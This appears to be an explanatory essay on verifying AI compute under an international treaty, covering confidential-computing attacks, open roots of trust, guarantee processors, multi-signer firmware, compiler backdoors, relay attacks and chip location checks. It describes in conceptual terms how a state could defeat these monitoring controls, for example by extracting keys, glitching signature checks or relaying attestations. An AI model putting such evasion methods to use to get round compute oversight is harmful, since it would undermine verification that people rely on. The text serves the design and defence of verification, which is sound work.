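The protected mode is part of *confidential computing*, which is meant to stop a computer's operator from reading or changing the work on it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat this protection on Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the later work. In the 2025 work, called TEE.fail, researchers also obtained keys that could undermine the protection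 on Nvidia's GPUs, according to SC Media.

The makers responded that they do not promise their products will resist such attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view, and neither company planned a fix. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, described in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but these are for devices outside data centers and are not the GPUs that train large models.

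The makers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a reputable cloud provider, whose staff have little reason to attack their own machines. But A owns its building, employs the technicians and may have had the chips for years. Cameras installed today cannot show whether A extracted keys before the agreement. If it did, a computer with no AI chip could produce valid reports. Even a report from a genuine chip may have come from a different machine than the one B asked about.

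*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from a data center under an adversary's control are probably insufficient on their own. They can still be useful as an extra check. If A's reports contradict the inspectors' list of chips, A would have to explain the discrepancy, but reports that match the list prove much less.

### Trusting the maker anyway

The cheapest option is to accept the chipmaker's signature and guard the machines. This may be good enough within one country. An American regulator checking an American company could treat Nvidia as a neutral party, and the company would take a large legal risk by tampering with its chips.

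Baker and colleagues consider the security problems between rival states severe and unsolved. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Security experts they interviewed recommended a separate part of the chip that handles only security, because a small circuit is easier to protect, but Nvidia's GPUs use a broader-purpose control processor. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Nvidia shipped roughly four million data center GPUs in 2023, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

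They allow that existing chips might turn out to be secure enough. Security can improve with use, and an up-to-date iPhone is much harder to break into now than it was in the early 2010s. But a state would be taking a large risk if it relied on that possibility when deciding whether to limit its own AI program.

The two states could reduce their dependence on the maker by working out the correct firmware hashes together. Baker and colleagues suggest simulating an approved startup inside a protected computer, so that A would not have to reveal its code. That computer would also need a root of trust, so this would help with the firmware hashes only if the states had already found a way to trust the protected computer.

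### Open designs that both sides review

The states could instead require chips to contain a root of trust with an open-source design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Engineers from both countries could search the design for hidden functions and, if the circuit is small enough, try to prove mathematically that it follows its specification.

They would then have to check that the factory built what they had reviewed. Laboratories can strip a chip layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning different layers in separate copies of the chip and examining only the part that handles security.

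The scan destroys the chip, so B could examine only a sample. If 1% of the chips had altered circuits, a sample of 300 would very probably include at least one of them, as with the empty servers. At $30,000 each, the lost chips would cost $9 million, plus the cost of the laboratory work. A state could afford that, but the check works only if the microscope would show the alteration.

Cankaya points to research on sabotaging chips by changing only the small amounts of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. The sabotage added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so it was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic, citing work suggesting that careful scanning could detect a different kind of sabotage, which adds a hidden analog circuit. Neither result shows how often inspectors would catch a state that had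 studied their methods.

An open root of trust could also be a decoy, even if its design is genuine. Baker and colleagues warn that B must confirm that the root of trust controls the rest of the chip. A perfect security circuit is useless if another circuit can start the processor without it. B's engineers would therefore have to understand some of the secret design around the open part, which the maker may refuse to show them.

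*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys threats from design to manufacture and concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm, and proposes neutral organizations to verify manufacturing. Such organizations might ease the conflict over trade secrets, but both states would have to trust their staff. None of this would help with the 200,000 chips that A already owns, because the open circuit would have to be built into new ones.

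### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would move the checks to a separate device. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a "guarantee processor" that would accompany each AI chip and produce verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behavior. An enclosure around the processor and chip would show whether anyone had tampered with them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the report.

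The guarantee processor can be slower, simpler and open to inspection because it is separate from the AI chip, which has to be fast and which its maker wants to sell quickly. The two states could review one guarantee processor design together, oversee its manufacture and use it with several generations of AI chips.

Baker and colleagues treat the device partly as a network tap, since it could monitor the data entering and leaving each chip. Earlier versions put more emphasis on a lock that would stop the chip from doing forbidden work. A lock could prevent violations rather than only report them, but A might fear that B would use it to shut down A's chips in a crisis. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger.

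A would need 200,000 devices at one per chip, and still 25,000 at one per eight-chip server. The strongest versions also require new hardware around the AI chip. B would have to check that each device was genuine, that it could see all of the chip's traffic and that nobody had opened the enclosure. A would want to know that each device contained no hidden transmitter.

Work since 2025 has addressed some of the parts. The company TamperSec is developing protective enclosures for AI hardware. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Quintus Kilbourn of the research firm Flashbots presented ways to develop open hardware that is easier to inspect, and Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from a chip's physical properties. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, calls for a publicly funded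 open research program. These efforts could make a guarantee processor more practical, but rival states would still have to trust the same complex device.

Cankaya thinks researchers should give much lower priority to general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rivals could both trust. The main reason is the experience of nuclear arms control.

### Why nuclear inspectors never got a trusted computer

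An inspector can check whether a warhead is genuine by measuring its radiation, but the measurements may reveal how the warhead works. Researchers therefore tried to build an *information barrier*, a device that takes the measurements and shows the inspector only "yes" or "no".

The host and the inspector both have to trust the same device, even though either might gain by tampering with it. The host fears that it will leak the measurements, and the inspector fears that a hidden switch will make it report a fake warhead as real.

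Testing cannot remove these fears, because a device might pass a million tests and still misbehave when it receives a signal known only to its builder. Taking a device apart may reveal a hidden circuit, but the examiners might damage the device or plant something in it, and finding nothing in one device does not prove that the next is clean. According to a review that Cankaya quotes, there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics.

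Researchers tried to avoid this problem by keeping the devices simple. One system, CIVET, ran jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. Another, TRIS, used custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation measurement. But Cankaya says three decades of work produced no mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips.

An AI verifier needs far more than that, because its computers may have to rerun language models with hundreds of billions of weights.

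### Using no shared chip

In Cankaya's design, each state uses its own devices, and the wiring lets the other state check their output, so the two states don't need a chip that both trust.

A splitter already lets A confirm that the data from B's network tap are only correct hashes. But the tap could still hide a message in the light itself, for example in its timing or wavelength, so A places its own gateway after the tap. The gateway turns the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits onward with a new laser, at times that A chooses, which removes any message hidden in the original light.

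A's gateway might change the hashes, so a second splitter after the gateway returns a copy to B's tap, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent. A can thus check B's tap, and B can check A's gateway, without either state opening the other's device.

B must also be able to send questions into the sealed environment where computers examine A's records, without giving those computers a way to send secrets back. A one-way optical link does this. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light traveling backward, and A can attach splitters to check for it.

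Some parts of the system need random numbers, and whoever chooses them could hide a message in them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and colleagues prevent this with a digital coin flip. Suppose A's device picks 1011 and B's picks 0110. Both devices commit to their numbers before either reveals its own. They then combine the numbers by writing 1 wherever the digits differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. If one side chooses at random and keeps its number secret until both have committed, the other cannot steer the result.

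The sealed environment contains at least three sets of computers: one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one from a third party. Splitters send the same records to every set. A verdict can leave only if all the sets agree on it, so A would have to corrupt the other sets as well as its own to get a false verdict out.

This protection is weaker if the computers share a flaw. Aircraft have long carried redundant computers that compare results, but mainly to catch accidental faults. A spy would look for a weakness that all the computers share, so the computers should come from different suppliers and have as little software in common as possible.

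The parts that both states must trust are therefore the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures around the equipment. A fused-glass splitter has no circuit that could run a hidden program, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. For a closer look, they can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

### The cost of trusting only your own devices

Each state still needs chips that it trusts. Cankaya would treat any chip as untrusted unless the state relying on it had made and assembled it at home. Few countries could do that, so the others would have to rely on an ally's chips.

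Even the United States and China might struggle to get chips they can trust. A tap can use simple logic, but the part that turns light into bits contains a sophisticated processor. Cankaya acknowledges that securing the supply chain for such parts takes years and expensive infrastructure, even if only one country's security agencies have to trust them. This conflicts with the aim of installing the system within weeks or months.

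Using several taps from different suppliers would reduce the risk. If A secretly took control of one tap, that tap's hashes would no longer match the others'. If A took control of them all, it would still have to make them report hashes of fake traffic that it could later produce and that would pass a rerun. That is harder than switching the taps off, though it might be possible for a state that can practice on copies of the equipment.

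It also helps if the device that makes the final comparison is very small, because a state could then realistically hope to prove its design correct. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research prototype that checks another processor's results before releasing them. Its checking circuit takes only 3,543 lines of hardware code, while Linux has millions of lines of software. However, TrustGuard relies on a single trusted checker, and the treaty system would need several that agree.

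Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could demonstrate the network device in a few months, with modest costs for parts. They have not yet settled how to install the devices securely, power them, or raise an alarm that neither side can suppress when two devices disagree. These problems matter because a hidden wire could defeat the scheme even if every chip were trustworthy.

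*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes another design in which neither state trusts the other's hardware. All of A's traffic passes through a device that belongs to B and commits to the encrypted data. A must later show that permitted computation can predict a randomly chosen output well. Better predictions leave less room to hide the results of other work in that output.

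Both designs also depend on guards and inspectors, whom B might use to steal secrets. Cankaya suggests A could require inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another.

In a comment included in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, one critic objected that the states would at least need a chip-tracking system that both trusted, to rule out hidden data centers. Cankaya agreed, but left the problem out of the design because the solutions seemed more political than technical.

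## Controlling who can sign and change the firmware

Even if the two states have no doubts about a chip's circuits and keys, whoever can sign new firmware for it decides what its reports mean. In Shavit's design, for example, the firmware logs hashes of the weights in the chip's memory. A dishonest signer could release a version 9 that skips the log whenever a job carries a certain label. The chip would correctly report, with its genuine key, that it runs version 9, but its log would be useless for verification.

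### How a chip accepts an update

An update normally goes through four steps:

1. Engineers write the source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the form the chip can run.
2. The maker signs a hash of the binary.
3. The chip checks the signature. A chip with *secure boot* repeats this check every time it starts.
4. The chip compares the version number with a minimum in its protected memory and refuses anything older. A successful update raises the minimum.

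The fourth step is *rollback protection*. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that lets State A edit the log, and version 8 fixes it. The signature on version 7 is still valid, so without rollback protection State A could reinstall version 7, edit the log and return to version 8 before the next inspection.

An attacker can also target the signature check itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes attacks that disturb a chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check. An unprotected chip may then accept unsigned firmware.

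Rollback protection does not force A to install version 8. If the update adds a rule, A could wait until State B has installed it, and then only A could break the rule. This matters less if the firmware only produces reports, because each report includes the firmware version and B can reject reports from an old one. If the firmware is supposed to block forbidden work, the chip has to enforce the update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the chip stop working unless it regularly receives a signed license that specifies the oldest acceptable version. With three-month licenses, A could still put off an update for longer than the 43 days of its declared training run. Shorter licenses would reduce the delay but give operators more work.

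### Three signatures out of five

A chipmaker usually signs firmware updates alone. Petrie and Aarne propose that the chip instead accept an update only with valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* authorized parties, counting each party once. Up to *k* − 1 dishonest signers then cannot approve an update by themselves, and the remaining parties can still approve one when up to *n* − *k* are absent.

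Suppose states A and B and three neutral parties each hold a key, and the chip requires three of the five signatures to install firmware. A and one corrupt neutral cannot approve an update, and updates can continue if any two signers are unavailable. But A and two neutrals could install firmware that B has rejected, and the three neutrals could install firmware that both states have rejected.

| Rule | Who can approve an update without B | Who can block an update |
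|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 | A and two neutrals, or all three neutrals | Any three signers |
| Any 4 of 5 | A and all three neutrals | Any two signers |
| All 5 | Nobody | Any one signer |
| A, B and at least one neutral | Nobody | A alone, B alone, or all three neutrals together |

The last rule protects both states without giving each neutral a veto. The chip could apply it by counting three votes for each state and one for each neutral, and requiring seven of the nine. A and the neutrals have only six votes, so they can't approve an update without the other state. When *k* of *n* votes are required, a party needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block an update, which here is three.

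Vetoes matter because a hostile majority could write rules aimed at one country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of firmware that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. Major powers would therefore probably insist on a veto. But a veto would also let the state most willing to accept risk block any tightening of the rules.

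Signers may also use an update to change the list of signers. Under the three-of-five rule, A and two neutrals could remove B permanently, so a change to the list should need stricter approval than a bug fix.

None of this changes the H100s that A already owns, because their permanent boot code requires Nvidia's signature. For those chips, the states could agree on a list of acceptable firmware versions and reject reports from chips running any other version. Enforcing a requirement for several signatures in the hardware itself would take a new chip or a separate guarantee processor beside the chip.

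### Comparing independent builds

The signers review source code but sign a binary, which people can hardly read, so they need to know that the binary was compiled from that source. They can check this if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same binary. A, B and a neutral party can then each compile version 8 in their own facilities and compare hashes. If one hash differs, nobody signs until they find out why.

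The cause may be innocent, since compilers and packaging tools often insert the time, a folder name or a random number into the binary. Engineers have to remove these differences first. Doing so is practical on a large scale. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, could reproduce over 98% of the packages planned for its next release. In May 2026, Debian began blocking new packages that failed the test. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes similar work on another version of Linux, including a fix for fwupd, an open-source program that installs firmware updates.

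Someone also has to rebuild the firmware, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent verifiers exist, even though programs such as the Chromium browser are already reproducible. A treaty could assign this task to each state. It should also require the maker to archive the exact source, tools and settings for every version. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) warns that outsiders who start from a published binary may be unable to recover this information.

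Matching hashes show that the binary came from the reviewed source, provided that the compilers had not been compromised. The source may still contain a backdoor that every reviewer missed. The match also does not show that A's chips run this binary, so B has to establish that through attestation. Finally, B's engineers need to see the source, which a chipmaker may want to keep secret.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

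A dishonest compiler could defeat the comparison. In 1974 a US Air Force study warned of compilers that insert hidden code, and *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explained how Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, had built one. He changed a compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another change that recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both changes whenever someone compiled it. He could then delete both from the source, and every new copy of the compiler would still contain them.

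If A, B and the neutral party all used such a compiler, their hashes would match and all three binaries would contain the same backdoor.

David Wheeler developed a test called *diverse double-compiling*. The simplest case involves a compiler that its makers built by compiling its source with an earlier copy of itself. To check it, B needs a second, unrelated compiler:

1. B compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting binary looks different from the suspect one, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave in the same way.
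2. B uses this new binary to compile the same source again.
3. B compares the result with the suspect compiler. If the source is a true description of the suspect compiler, the two are identical to the last bit.

A compiler like Thompson's would fail, because its hidden code appears nowhere in the source and the second compiler would not add it. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports a mathematical proof of the method and tests on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted compiler.

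The second compiler can be slow, and it can contain malicious code as long as that code does not affect the test. To cheat the test, A would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways without knowing which second compiler B will choose, and B could write its own. This suits rival states because each can run the test with tools it trusts. But passing the test only shows that the source is worth reading, and someone still has to check it for backdoors.

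### Public logs and Apple's servers

The signers might also approve two versions, an honest public one and a secret one for some of A's chips. A public log of releases makes this harder, because nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. If B accepts reports only from versions in the log, a secret version is useless to A. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) adds monitors that rebuild every changed program in such a log and raise an alarm if a hash does not match.

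Apple already runs a system of this kind for AI, called *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles requests that need larger models than an iPhone can run. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's attestation and encrypts the data so that only servers whose software appears in a public log can read it. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, including a readable version of the startup code. An outside observer watches Apple's checks on the hardware.

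In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centers, which use Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, parts that could leak users' data need attestations from at least two independent suppliers. But the phones still trust only software that Apple has approved, and nobody outside Apple could stop a bad release, although it would leave lasting evidence.

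An AI agreement would need stricter terms. A could finish a forbidden run in about two weeks with all its chips, so a 90-day delay in publication would be too long. The signers should have the software before any chip accepts it. Apple also publishes only part of its source code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the whole system and compare hashes.

### Shared equipment in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have long had to use equipment that the other side can physically access. They use *authentication* to mean the inspector's check that a device works properly, and *certification* to mean the host's check that it is safe and reveals no secrets. B would authenticate its network tap in A's data center, and A would certify it.

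Each side wants to be the last to handle the device. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days ahead. With an inspector present, the host could spend eight hours examining the equipment and could partly take it apart. The host also stored it between visits. Inspectors then mainly checked that the radiation detectors responded to a known source. They did little or no testing for tampered software, which was acceptable only because the measurements were so simple.

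MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way around the problem. The two sides design the device together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one at random to use and another to take home and dismantle. If the host has tampered with three of six copies, the inspector has a 50% chance of taking a tampered one home, where a good laboratory should discover the change. The chance that the inspector uses a tampered copy and takes home a clean one is 30%, and taking two copies home would cut this to 15%.

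MacArthur and colleagues also rule out secret keys and sealed "black boxes", so that each side can examine everything. A chip that signs reports must contain a secret key, so attestation would break this rule. B's tap only computes hashes, so it could meet the rule more easily.

Even if a program's binary matches its source exactly, other software on the device may have been tampered with. Vavrek and colleagues demonstrated this on a radiation detector. They altered a standard software library that the measurement program used, so that the detector counted some gamma rays twice. They did not change the program itself, so its hash would have stayed the same. A host could use this trick to remove a tenth of the material from a warhead and still pass inspection.

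Vavrek and colleagues caught the tampering by testing the whole device. Before handing it over, the inspector runs it through a secret random sequence of settings, including false dates and times, and records the results. If the device is unaltered, running the same sequence afterward should give statistically similar results. In the trials this exposed two kinds of attack, but a state could design subtler ones, and the researchers still call authentication an open problem.

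### Urgent patches

A security flaw may need to be fixed before a careful review of the patch can be finished. Suppose researchers discover on Monday that version 8 lets an operator edit the log. A could exploit the flaw during the six weeks B's engineers might need to review the patch, but if they sign it on Tuesday, they may approve a new backdoor. B may also learn from the patch how to attack A's chips before A has repaired them.

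Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures to adjust a setting within an agreed range than to replace the firmware. The signers could then tighten a limit quickly, but a patch for the log would probably have to change the program itself and so need the larger number of signatures.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that all the major powers sign each firmware version, which then expires after about three months. New systems might start with one month, since early versions will probably have more bugs. Expiry forces everyone to update, but it also lets each signer threaten to withhold its signature. A state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign the next version and shut down everyone else's chips.

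The proposal therefore lets a majority extend the life of the current version. This keeps the chips running during a dispute, but it also leaves any flaw in that version in use. A majority could also sign the new version in public and secretly extend the old one for use in a hidden data center. A possible remedy is to keep each signing key in a device that numbers every signature and blocks conflicting ones, but nobody has worked out the details. With only three signers, two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

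*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers a permanent fallback, a basic set of rules that the chip would return to when a firmware version expires. These rules would allow only small or harmless computations, so hospitals and businesses could perhaps keep working while the states argued. But the fallback would be very hard to build into early devices, and Petrie and Aarne point out that if it has a flaw, nobody could force operators to repair it.

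If B uses the firmware only for reports, it can stop relying on version 8 as soon as it learns of the flaw, give its engineers the six weeks, and meanwhile depend on network taps, recomputation and inspectors. A system that uses firmware to block forbidden work doesn't allow for this delay, which is a good reason to begin with reports.

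## Tying an attestation to the right machine

Suppose State B sends a random number to a chip in rack 12 of A's data center and asks for a signed report. The report comes back with a genuine signature, the right random number and the approved firmware hash. B can conclude that some genuine chip with approved firmware signed the report, but not that this chip was in rack 12. The server there could have carried out a *relay attack*, forwarding the request to a compliant chip in another building while its own chips did something else.

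B could insist on an answer signed with a particular key, but that helps only if B knows which key belongs in rack 12. If A supplied the list of keys, A may have included the other chip's key from the start.

### The cuckoo attack

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) described the problem for ordinary PCs. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that reports which software the computer has started. The maker's certificate shows only that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, so malicious software on a user's PC can forward her requests to a TPM in the attacker's machine. That TPM's report is correct for the attacker's machine, but the user takes it as evidence that her infected PC is clean. Parno named this the *cuckoo attack*, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

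Stronger cryptography does not help, because the attacker doesn't have to forge anything. The signature is real, and the random number shows that it is recent. Parno wrote out the user's assumptions as rules of logic and found that they implied the same computer was both trustworthy and untrustworthy. The faulty rule was that a TPM is inside a computer whenever the computer reports that it is. The user instead needs evidence that the computer cannot fake, such as a direct wire to the TPM or the word of a trusted person who knows which key the computer's TPM holds.

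Disconnecting the PC from the network is not enough either, since an attacker who has extracted a TPM's key can store it on the PC beforehand. Parno's user could also trust someone to guard the PC, but B can't do the same for the chips because A owns the building where they are.

### Recording each key at the machine

Inspectors can start by going to the rack and recording which key is in which server. They should not rely on labels, because these can be faked. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with the missing machines' serial numbers on stickers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and a signed report from a running chip as confirmation.

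The inspectors also have to get that report without it passing through A's software. If they plug a laptop into the server, the server's programs may carry the messages to the chip and could forward them elsewhere. Parno preferred a special port that leads directly to the security chip, but this would require manufacturers to redesign their machines. Printing a hash of the key on the case would be cheaper, though someone could replace the label. For chips that A already owns, the safest method is probably to take the chip out and start it in a test machine that B brings.

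If each test took half an hour, ten teams would need 156 eight-hour days to test all 25,000 of A's servers. They could instead test a random 300 from a list that A had committed to, as in the chip count. That would take two days and would probably expose a list in which 1% of the entries were false.

B could also ask A to send in particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe a version for export controls, in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centers already replace chips that fail (about nine in 2,000 each year in one study), so removing a few more would be a small burden. The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the right country. It works less well in an AI agreement, because A could fetch the chip from a hidden site in its own territory and still deliver it on time.

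Even if the list of keys is correct, A could have copied a key before the inspectors arrived, or could move the chip after they leave.

### Seals and hardware fingerprints

To keep the list accurate between visits, inspectors can seal each server after recording its keys. A then has to break a seal to swap a chip. But software on a sealed server could still forward B's questions over the network. B's network taps may record this if they cover every cable. Sealing also doesn't correct any mistakes inspectors made when recording the keys.

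Another kind of tag uses neighboring machines, which regularly check that the others are still there. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains that these checks show that the machines are together, but not where they are. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences, so that a stolen key would be useless. In their test, the processing units of a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they get access varies from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint. B supplies a starting number that changes the race, so A cannot reuse an old answer.

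On 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run of the race identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Running it twice and keeping the better match raised this to 100%. Nobody knows yet whether the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or are moved, or whether they remain distinct among 200,000 chips.

B also has to collect the answers in advance. Each run takes 2.9 seconds, and the test registered each chip with eight runs per starting number. At that rate, preparing a year of daily challenges would take about 2.4 hours per chip. Tee and Happel would do this before the chips are sold. For chips A already has, B would have to collect the answers in a machine that A cannot watch, or A could save them too. Fingerprints do not prevent relays, because the right chip gives the right fingerprint wherever it is.

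### Challenging every chip at once

Suppose A has copied the keys of 5,000 chips and then dismantled the chips for parts. One ordinary computer could sign for all of them. B can make this harder by giving each of the 200,000 declared chips a different task at the same moment and requiring the results within 12 seconds. Each task is large enough to occupy a whole chip for ten seconds, so no chip has time to do another chip's task as well as its own.

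The 195,000 remaining chips could not complete 200,000 tasks, so A would have to leave some blank or make up the results. If B recomputed 120 results chosen at random, it would have about a 95% chance of finding a false one. A daily challenge would take up 0.014% of the chips' time.

A could still cheat by using newer chips that finish two tasks in the time allowed. It could also run the 5,000 chips at a hidden site, where they would do their assigned tasks and send back the results. But A would not know when the next challenge was coming, so it would have to keep the hidden site connected all the time, and B might discover the connection. The test counts the chips on A's list but doesn't show where they are, and it can't detect chips that were never on the list.

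### Binding the report to the channel

A could also let one chip sign the report and another do the work. To prevent this, software in the protected part of the approved machine creates a fresh key for its encrypted connection with B and includes a hash of that key in the signed report. A machine in between can pass the encrypted messages along but cannot read or change them. B then knows the data it sends will reach the software described in the report.

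The program that B is talking to may be separate from the program that produces the report, so the report could be relayed from another machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) prevents this with a secret that both programs can derive only if they run on the same machine. One program encrypts B's random number with the secret, and the other has to decrypt it. If the report came from another machine, the decryption fails. This works as long as A can't extract the secrets from the hardware.

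None of this shows B where the processor is, since A can forward the entire encrypted connection to another building. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second signature, from a security chip that belongs to the data center. The processor's maker vouches for the processor, the data center's operator vouches for the security chip, and the design checks that both signatures describe the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues tested it on Intel processors in Google's cloud.

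The design depends on the operator's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and business than it could gain by attacking its own machines. Their argument is plausible when a bank rents servers from Google, but in an AI agreement the operator is A, the suspected cheater. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which also combines a machine's report with a certificate from its owner, does not cover attackers with physical access to the owner's machines. B could rely on a second security chip only if its own inspectors installed the chip and sealed it in place.

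### Timing the reply

A relay takes time, and no signal can travel faster than light. *Distance bounding* uses this to set a limit on how far away a chip can be. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 100 km of distance:

greatest distance in km = 100 × (total delay − shortest possible computing time, both in milliseconds)

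Suppose B has a trusted server near A's data center, and the chip's reply arrives after 3 milliseconds. If the chip needs at least 2 milliseconds to sign, at most 1 millisecond is left for the signal to travel both ways, so the chip is within 100 km of the server. Several such servers, called landmarks, narrow the area further.

| Delay that computing cannot explain | Greatest distance | What B can tell |
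|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | Roughly which country |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | Which region |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 10 km | Which city |
| 20 nanoseconds | 2 m | Which rack |

B would have to know the signing time to within about 20 nanoseconds to tell one rack from the next. A variation of even one millisecond would be 50,000 times too large. Timing can therefore show which region a chip is in, but not which rack. A landmark inside the data center would remove most of the network delay but not the variation in signing time.

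A slow or irregular calculation makes the distance measurement unreliable. In 2008 TPMs took at least half a second to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times, so Parno ruled timing out. Tee and Happel's fingerprints have the same problem. A variation of just 1% in a 2.9-second run would be 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 km. A could also speed up the calculation and use the time saved to hide a longer distance.

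A can always delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes, an unexpected delay is a warning sign. Making a chip look closer is harder. A could use faster connections than B assumed, so B should calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 150 km per millisecond. A could also take control of a landmark, or place a decoy with a copied key near one so that the reply arrives on time but from the wrong machine.

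### Location checks in 2026

The United States is developing these checks to stop chip smuggling, and most recent work concerns that problem. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the American think tank IAPS, proposed timing replies from AI chips to check their location. GPS would be more precise, but it is easy to fake, and its signals often cannot get through data center walls.

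**Nvidia's software.** In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers can use to monitor their chips. It relies on data from the servers and the delay in their communications. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold for data centers. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

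The Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department one year to require a way of checking that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. In mid-November, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December.

The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including timed replies and on-site inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. The semiconductor industry's main US association said the bill's tracking requirements might be infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company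 could meet the requirements (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026).

Georgetown University's CSET published the most thorough recent evaluation, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. The researchers judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria. CSET rejected mail-in inspections as not secure enough, but Avellar and Grunewald rate their version as highly effective.

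The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios. One researcher explains in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up on suspicious results, and they recommend that a neutral third party run the landmarks.

CSET calls the cost of timed replies feasible but "non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the price of the chips.

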